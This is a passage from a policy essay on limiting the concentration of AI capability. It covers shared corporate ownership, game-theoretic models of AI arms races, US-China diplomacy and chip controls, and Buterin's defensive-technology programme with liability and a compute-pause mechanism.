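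Both figures are extremely high, and votes could be even less equal than profits. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says these numbers are only for illustration and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. But founders who already control a company have little reason to agree to that.

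Even with one vote per share, poor people would have almost no say. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. He also notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, and compares this to citizens delegating power to elected officials. The comparison is weak because a rich shareholder gets millions of votes, while each citizen gets only one in an election.

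A better argument for the proposal is that the government and the company would limit each other's power. The government could still ban unsafe products or stop development, while the company would have legal protection against seizure. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. By contrast, very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

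Bostrom also proposes some physical protection. The company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys. Suppose nine countries held keys and the data centres kept running only while at least four of those countries sent regular messages. No country could shut the company down alone, but any six could do so by withholding their messages.

This could restrain a government that wanted to seize the company, but the same protections might make the company harder to stop if its own leaders were the danger. Shareholders can sue or replace a board only while courts and police enforce their rights. If the company's AI could do the work of soldiers and its leaders ignored a court order, owning shares wouldn't help much. Shared ownership therefore also needs something like the audits and rules in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

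The number of companies matters too. In the single-company version, the government might help the chosen company by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. That would create the kind of unchecked leader Buterin fears. Bostrom doesn't take a side between one company and several. Several companies would limit one another's power and profits, but one company with a large lead could pause for safety work without being overtaken.

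Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* prefers a joint project between countries, modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Intelsat members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. The proposed project would have a monopoly on AGI and safeguards to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. Bostrom thinks China might likewise continue its own AGI projects even if it owned part of an American company, since the United States could still refuse to sell it the most capable AI.

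## Why do arms races make it hard to limit the concentration of capability?

Rivals such as the United States and China don't trust each other with a lead in AI. This tempts each side to cut safety work to move faster. It also makes each side reluctant to share its capability or accept a limit on it.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

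| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds a working AI | 1 |
| A rival builds a working AI | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little, but if μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

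Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the team gains ε*se*/μ. But half the time it would have won anyway and now has a slightly more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

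*s* = μ/(2*e*)

If this is more than 1, both teams take full precautions. With μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, *s* is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

The race becomes more dangerous if both teams can see how capable the other is. Suppose one team leads by Δ and sets its safety at *s*. To overtake it, the other team has to set its own safety at least Δ lower. That is worth doing if *s* − Δ, its payoff from winning, is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety no higher than Δ/*e*. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams are exactly equal, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

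For μ = 1.5, the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams reduces the danger when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

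The teams also lose from this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by AI developers to share very large profits, and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams with *e* = 1, that payoff is half the chance of avoiding disaster. When both know everyone's capability, each can expect about 0.24, while two fully careful teams would each expect 0.5. Both would gain from a binding agreement to be careful, but without one, each does better by being a little less careful than the other. A pledge to share profits helps because it makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lowering *e*.

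The model is highly simplified. It assumes that teams can't talk, quit or learn as they go, and that complete precautions remove all the danger, which nobody can promise for advanced AI. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down. If customers pay more for a reliable product, competition will encourage some kinds of safety work, though probably not the kinds that guard against rare disasters.

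### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a state's chance of beating its rival is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, an 88% chance when *m* is 10, and a near-certain win when *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning.

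Luck also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capability, they may both relax if they are far apart, but they may cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so in most races it is safer for both sides to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

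They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology refines an old one, and less decisive when researchers still have to find an idea that works. AI has some of both. Companies have made fairly predictable gains by using more computing power, but a new training method can change which company leads. The race is also more dangerous when the loser can cause a disaster too. That seems true of AI, since several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

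A state can also race against a rival that is barely competing. During the Second World War, American physicists hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Hiding capability may calm an unregulated race in some cases, but it also makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. When each can hide its capability, they find it harder to keep to a moderate pace.

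### Why every limit looks like surrender

Having a rival also makes people less willing to limit their own strength. A company that publishes its model, or a government that caps the size of its data centres, gives up an advantage that its rival may keep. Whether it should still accept the limit depends on how it ranks the possible results. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

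| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race and your rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back and your rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is best if the rival holds back too. With these numbers, each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will.

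That threshold rises quickly as the consequences of being left behind get worse. If holding back alone is worth −3 instead of 1, a side has to be more than 83% sure that its rival will hold back too. A government that believes falling behind means being conquered will treat almost any limit as surrender, even if it would much prefer that both sides held back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman think the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first. The racers may also lose control of a system built in a hurry. And a government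 or company that wins could use its advantage against its own citizens, undermining the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect. They conclude that cooperation is preferable and achievable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

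These arguments depend on how dangerous each side thinks the technology is. Suppose a government values winning alone at 5, mutual restraint at 4, and a disaster at 0. It should prefer to race alone if the risk of disaster is below 20%, and to hold back with its rival if the risk is higher. Officials therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if they put the risk at 1%, and a trust dilemma if they put it at 50%. Evidence that persuades both governments of the danger could help them reach an agreement more than goodwill does.

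International rivalry also protects concentrated power within a country, because a government that sees its largest AI companies as a defence against a foreign power has little reason to break them up or make them share their models. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who takes that view will think most of the limits in Buterin's "Balance of Power" are reckless.

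### A lead for democracies

One response to an arms race is to try to win it by a wide margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence well before China does. He thinks a close race would leave no time for safety work, while a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it making the technology safe. To protect that lead, he wants AI companies to guard their models against theft far more strictly.

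Amodei made a similar proposal the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, limit its adversaries' access to them and gain military superiority through AI. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In January 2026 he argued again for denying China advanced chips, partly because this would give democracies time to develop AI more carefully. He also wanted firm limits on what democratic governments do with AI, such as a ban on using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens.

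The race model partly supports them. When *e* = 1 and both sides know their relative positions, the risk of disaster is 90% if the leader is 0.1 ahead and zero if it is 1 ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

But the model assigns the lead at random, while real countries compete for it. If each American advance makes China try harder, both may speed up without the gap between them growing. The leader must also be willing to slow down once it is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. It also predicts that racing will divert time and money from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China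 to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy that keeps the public from debating the risks.

The strategy is also meant to concentrate power. A coalition that could impose its will on every other country would answer only to its own voters, and a small group inside it might control the AI. Limits like Amodei's would then matter a great deal, because nobody outside the coalition could enforce them.

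### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with attacks on power plants or data centres. This threat would deter every state from trying. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation fairly well, because data centres are large and vulnerable.

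The great attraction is that it needs no trust. It would also prevent a monopoly without anyone having to create a world authority.

However, progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, so a government would have to guess when its rival was getting too close. It might attack an ordinary training run or wait too long. A state could hide its project, spread it over many sites or advance through better methods, which can't be bombed. The victim of an attack might also retaliate, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. If sabotage worked best as a surprise, each side would be tempted to strike first. Clear warnings and agreed inspections would reduce these dangers, but they require some of the cooperation that the strategy was meant to do without.

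### A single shared project

Rivals could also merge. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend this where possible, because it reduces both the number of teams and the enmity between them. A single project could work on safety for as long as its members wanted.

Governments came closest to trying this with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side preferred the order that would leave the other exposed in the meantime. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

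AI negotiators would face the same problem. The leader would have to hand over its best models before it could be sure the other members had no secret project. The shared project would also have no competitor, so the only checks on it would be its voting rules and its safeguards against a takeover by one member. It would end the race, but by creating the largest concentration of capability of all these strategies.

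### The same limits for everyone

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin argues that if the world has to limit anyone, it should limit everyone equally, and that countries should do the hard work of cooperating on this instead of letting one party dominate the rest. A rule that binds only some countries leaves the others stronger and gives the bound countries a reason to break it. Buterin proposes a way to cut the world's AI computing power for a year or two, which would affect every country at once.

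The history of arms control gives his view some support. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead set the same limit of zero for the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

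The same limit can require some countries to give up much more than others. For example, the Soviet Union had to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States did. A cap on computing power would require the most from the country with the most chips, which in 2026 is the United States.

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing such a cap for now, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The cap would have to fall every year to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, as in Toner's comparison with uranium.

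### Chips and open models in late 2026

The United States has mostly chosen to protect its lead, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own, and he thought China was "probably many years behind". AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again that week, partly to stop Chinese organisations from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

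People evade the export controls on chips. In December, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Chips are small and valuable, so exporters can route them through other countries.

Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than chips, since each one is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. This makes ASML's near-monopoly on the most advanced machines important. The Dutch government has blocked exports of ASML's best machines to China since 2019 and began requiring licences for some older models in 2023. These restrictions gave China a strong reason to build its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips.

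Controls on chips don't stop finished models from spreading. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A follower four months behind can do 79% as much useful work as the leader if AI's output doubles each year, but only 22% as much if it grows a hundredfold each year.

Open models may be further behind than public tests indicate. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, which may make the model look better than it is. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

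Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index in early December. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to a study by the Republican chairs of two House committees that The Record covered in November. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep such models out of federal contract work.

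All this makes it harder for one country to restrict open models. If the United States banned its own companies from releasing them, American customers could download more Chinese ones. A lag of a few months also makes a permanent American monopoly less likely, but this depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away their best models, which they could stop doing at any time.

### Promises between companies

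Companies find it just as hard to hold back alone. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than a thousand people later signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic unsafe, and the organisers cited this decision among their reasons. The race model predicts such a withdrawal, since a company that pauses alone falls behind and gives the world little extra time. That doesn't excuse the withdrawal, because a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when competitors are close.

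A joint promise avoids that problem but may break the law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Antitrust law exists to prevent companies from restricting output together, and a slowdown restricts output whatever the motive. An agreement written by a government would probably be legally safer and harder for the companies to abuse.

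So far the US government has asked for much less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help each company trust the others a little more, but the accord is a poor substitute for a shared limit on speed.

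### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China began to talk about AI in 2026. On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls stayed off the agenda. Xi Jinping visited Washington within a week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

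Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible. Keeping humans involved does not threaten either side's lead, whereas a cap on chips or models would.

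Xi's support for coordination is also weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks, because a country that is behind usually gains from limits on the one ahead. But his support could still be sincere, and the United States can find out with little effort by asking what inspections China would accept.

### What could turn a race into a bargain?

Rivals need to be able to catch cheating early enough that the cheater ends up worse off. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above arrive every year for ten years. If both sides hold back throughout, each gets 30. A side that cheats in secret gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, and then both race and get 2 a year. If the rival finds out after one year, the cheater gets only 22 in total, so it should keep the agreement. The cheater comes out ahead only if it stays undetected for more than five years.

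The threat of punishment doesn't deter a cheater who can win the race for good, because nobody can punish them afterwards. A cheater who gains an unbeatable lead in the first year and keeps getting a payoff of 4 a year ends up with 40 after ten years. An agreement on superintelligence therefore needs inspections that can detect a secret project before it succeeds. This is easier the sooner governments begin, because a secret project that starts from weaker AI would take longer to succeed.

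The leader can also bargain with the laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example, since it promises help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that give up the bomb. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, because the leader stops sharing if the laggard breaks its promise. When the prize for being first is very large, though, the deal works only if the laggard is neither too close behind nor too far back. That seems plausible, because a close rival would rather try to win and a very distant one has little to offer in return.

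In AI, the leader might share medical models, safety methods or a guaranteed supply of computing power for civilian use. This would spread many of the benefits but leave the most dangerous capability with the leader, so the bargain would reduce the danger of the race more than the concentration of power. The laggard would probably want limits on the leader too.

### How well does the race description fit?

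The description fits companies fairly well. They compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and one of them gave up its promise to pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe choices in a game that simplified the race. Such a game can't show how managers at a real company would behave when a bad decision could kill people, or when a careful one could cost them billions.

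The evidence for an arms race between countries is more mixed. The United States restricts chip exports and its officials speak of supremacy. But Chinese companies publish models that Americans can download, which would be a strange choice if they believed that whoever developed advanced AI first would rule everyone else. They may be doing it to win customers and reduce the profits of American companies, which would make this more a trade rivalry than an arms race. Nobody knows whether getting there first would give a country lasting dominance. If AI keeps improving gradually and followers keep catching up within months, a country can tolerate being second, and the case for giving up safety to be first is weak.

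In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and the United States was ahead. By then the Americans had already decided to build many more missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the following years catching up.

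## Can defensive technology reduce the need for central control?

People fear a rival's lead less when they can protect themselves against it, and a dangerous technology needs less policing if misusing it does little damage. Both points support d/acc, the programme Vitalik Buterin set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and defended against critics in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He thinks that companies seeking profit won't develop enough protective technology. He wants people to deliberately speed up its development, and to favour the kinds that don't make everyone depend on a powerful authority.

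### Mountains and castles

Buterin's main example of a society that benefits from easy defence is Switzerland, where local governments hold a lot of power and voters settle major questions in referendums. He thinks the mountains helped this system survive, because a small community that is hard to invade doesn't need a strong ruler to protect it. He says the same of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where many people long lived outside the control of any state. By contrast, government was harsh on the open steppes of Eurasia, where attack was easy.

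These examples don't prove much, since mountains can protect warlords as well as democrats. Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. A medieval castle also made defence easy, but mainly for the lord who owned it, and Buterin says this isn't the kind of defence he wants. The key factor seems to be whether ordinary people can afford the defence.

Good defences can also spare a society some arguments over whom to punish. Buterin once advised Gitcoin, a scheme that lets small donors direct money to public projects, and proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many users hated the idea, and he concluded that groups agree much more easily on what to support than on whom to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, officials have less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

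### What goes wrong without each part

Spreading technology widely while ignoring defence may prevent one particular dictatorship, but where attack is easy, Buterin expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power and keeps it. Defence without decentralization requires trusting the people at the centre, who can be wrong. For example, the World Health Organization took a long time to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Decentralized defence without acceleration requires stopping everyone else from advancing, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin thinks restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not forever.

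The defensive and decentralized parts can conflict with each other. In a model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, large organisations build defences with the newest science, while attackers belong to small groups that are *T* years behind. If science advances at a yearly rate *g*, this lag multiplies the defenders' relative strength by

(1 + *g*)^*T*

With a 20-year lag, the multiplier is 1.8 if science advances by 3% a year and 2.7 if it advances by 5%. Faster science therefore helps defence, even if most discoveries are more useful for attack. But this benefit exists only because small groups are behind. At 3% growth, the multiplier falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if AI gives them half of what they lack. If AI gives them all of it, the multiplier falls to 1 and faster science no longer helps defence. Since d/acc deliberately spreads capability to small groups, it needs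 defences that work against well-equipped attackers.

### What people have built so far

Buterin's programme covers physical, biological, cyber and information defence. He distinguishes cyber from information defence by whether people easily agree on who the attacker is, as they do with a stolen password but not with a disputed news story.

Biological defence includes cleaning indoor air, for example with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. When British scientists tested it in 2022, five ceiling lamps in a room-sized chamber removed about 98% of the bacteria in the air, but this doesn't show that fewer people would get ill. During a measles outbreak in Philadelphia in 1941, 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with an older type of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in classrooms without lamps. Later school trials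 mostly failed to repeat this result, perhaps because the children also met in places without lamps, such as buses.

Early detection gives people time to react. Scientists who sequenced virus fragments in San Diego's sewage found new Covid variants up to two weeks before patient testing did. But they knew which virus to look for, and an unknown pathogen would be harder to notice.

These defences can work without being perfect or compulsory. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and cleaner air halves that number. If 60% of people also take precautions that cut transmission by 70%, each case leads to

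3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87

new cases. The outbreak shrinks even though 40% of people did nothing. The same measures would fail against measles, because one case can lead to 15 others and more than four would remain.

In computer security, the US military research agency DARPA held the finals of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. But they missed 16 of the planted flaws, and an intruder may need only one flaw to break in.

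Formal verification offers stronger protection. Programmers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. An Australian team did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, and needed about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. DARPA later put seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers access to part of its computer system for six weeks. They couldn't take over the flight controls. A proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, and the amount of work required has kept verification rare. AI should greatly reduce that work. Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

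The best-known information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add corrections to other people's posts. Its software models each user's rating of a note roughly as

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If a note appeals only to one political side, the last term accounts for its good ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note when the score reaches about 0.4, which usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree with each other. Researchers at the University of Washington found that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, because much of the sharing happened before the note. No central fact-checker decides what is true, but X still owns the system and can change the rules.

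Physical defence has fewer measured results. Buterin emphasises infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online. Starlink is a useful defence, but it leaves a lot of power with one person. It belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, and in 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Solar panels and batteries fit d/acc better, because their owners can keep using them without the maker's permission.

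### Using AI to build defences

AI could speed up the development of some of these defences. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends identifying the AI applications that would most reduce catastrophic risk and developing them sooner, for example by preparing data and paying for computing power. If AI is improving quickly, having a defence a few months earlier could mean it is ready before the threat it guards against.

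In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of more specific proposals. One would use AI to translate 100 million lines of old open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Such errors have caused about 70% of the serious security flaws at some large software companies. The project would cost about $100 million, which seems cheap for the protection it might give, but no company would earn much by securing software that everyone uses for free.

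### Who pays?

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) identifies the undersupply of safety as one of the main gaps in d/acc. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. But the prospect of such profits would also encourage companies to keep their vaccines proprietary, which Buterin wants to avoid.

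Buterin's own contribution came partly from a windfall, which nobody can plan a defence programme around. The creators of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency sent him half of its supply to promote it, and the coins' paper value soon passed $1 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. Some of the money went to Balvi, a fund that supports open-source work on air filtering, vaccines and disease detection.

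He has also promoted quadratic funding, in which a central pool adds to people's donations. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the individual donations, a project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

or a share of that amount if the pool is too small. A hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 raises only $100. This rewards wide support without a committee. However, one person with a hundred fake accounts could also raise $10,000. Buterin acknowledges the criticism that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, where familiar apps win money and the obscure code beneath them gets none.

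His newer method, deep funding, gives jurors narrower questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. AI models estimate all the other comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' answers are given the most weight. This may distribute money better, but somebody still has to provide it.

Governments will probably have to pay for most large defences, such as better ventilation in schools, but government funding doesn't have to mean central control. For example, DARPA paid for the Cyber Challenge, and the finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use.

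### If advanced AI arrives first

Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from critics in the AI safety community. They said that d/acc might work if strong AI were half a century away, but that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later, people also have to slow down the bad technologies as well as speed up the good ones.

Even if AI speeds up research, people still have to put the defences in place, as with vaccines. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. To improve the air in all of them within two years, workers would have to finish more than 8,000 a day.

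Spreading AI among many companies may not be enough either. Buterin doubts that competing superintelligent AIs would stay in balance, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. In Ethereum, the share of the most popular program for running the network fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Buterin prefers AI tools under close human direction and, eventually, brain-computer interfaces that help people keep up.

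The blogger Scott Alexander has a different answer, which he calls "plan C". The most careful AI companies would race ahead, then use their lead to make their AI safe before others catch up. Buterin objects that every group thinks it is the good one. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warns that if several laboratories adopted the plan, they might come to see one another as threats.

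In 2025 he proposed buying time with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to slow AI everywhere. He calls both temporary. He expects laptops to be able to do what a supercomputer can do today in about five years, so the defences have to be ready by then.

### Liability for AI disasters

Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model trained for about $6 million. Liability can apply to a harmful model whatever its training cost, but the main question is who should pay.

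| Who pays | Reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Decides what to do with the AI | May be poor or anonymous |
| Deployer, who offers the AI as a service | Has money and can watch for misuse | May not exist if people run an open model themselves |
| Developer | Can make the model safer before release | Has little control over an open model afterwards |
| Owner of equipment that an AI hijacks | Can secure the equipment | Is also a victim |

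Buterin likes user liability because it encourages companies to build tools that do what their users intend, instead of AI that acts on its own. He would also hold deployers and developers liable, so that someone in the chain has enough money to pay damages. Liability for the owners of hijacked equipment fits d/acc best, since it would give every laboratory, hospital and data centre a reason to improve its defences.

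Small owners may have little financial reason to secure their equipment. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year that an AI hijacks its equipment and does $100 million of damage. Better security would halve the chance and cost $200,000 a year. If the laboratory can pay for all the damage, the security saves it $500,000 a year on average and is worth buying. But if the laboratory has only $10 million to lose, the security saves it $50,000 a year, which is less than it costs. Compulsory insurance could fix this, though it might also push small owners to hand their computers over to a few large cloud companies, which would concentrate power again.

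Liability is also least effective against the most severe disasters. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and courts have little power over militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence.

### A weekly permission to run

As a stronger measure, Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would not need signatures. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's.

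This brings back some central authority. Three bodies would have power over nearly every large AI data centre, and governments would have to make chip manufacturers install the lock and let inspectors check it. But this power would be much narrower than the surveillance Bostrom describes. The signers couldn't read people's data, choose which projects go ahead or exempt their friends.

Each signer's power depends on how many signatures the machines need. Suppose each signer has an independent 2% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a cyberattack or blackmail, and a 60% chance of withholding it in a real emergency.

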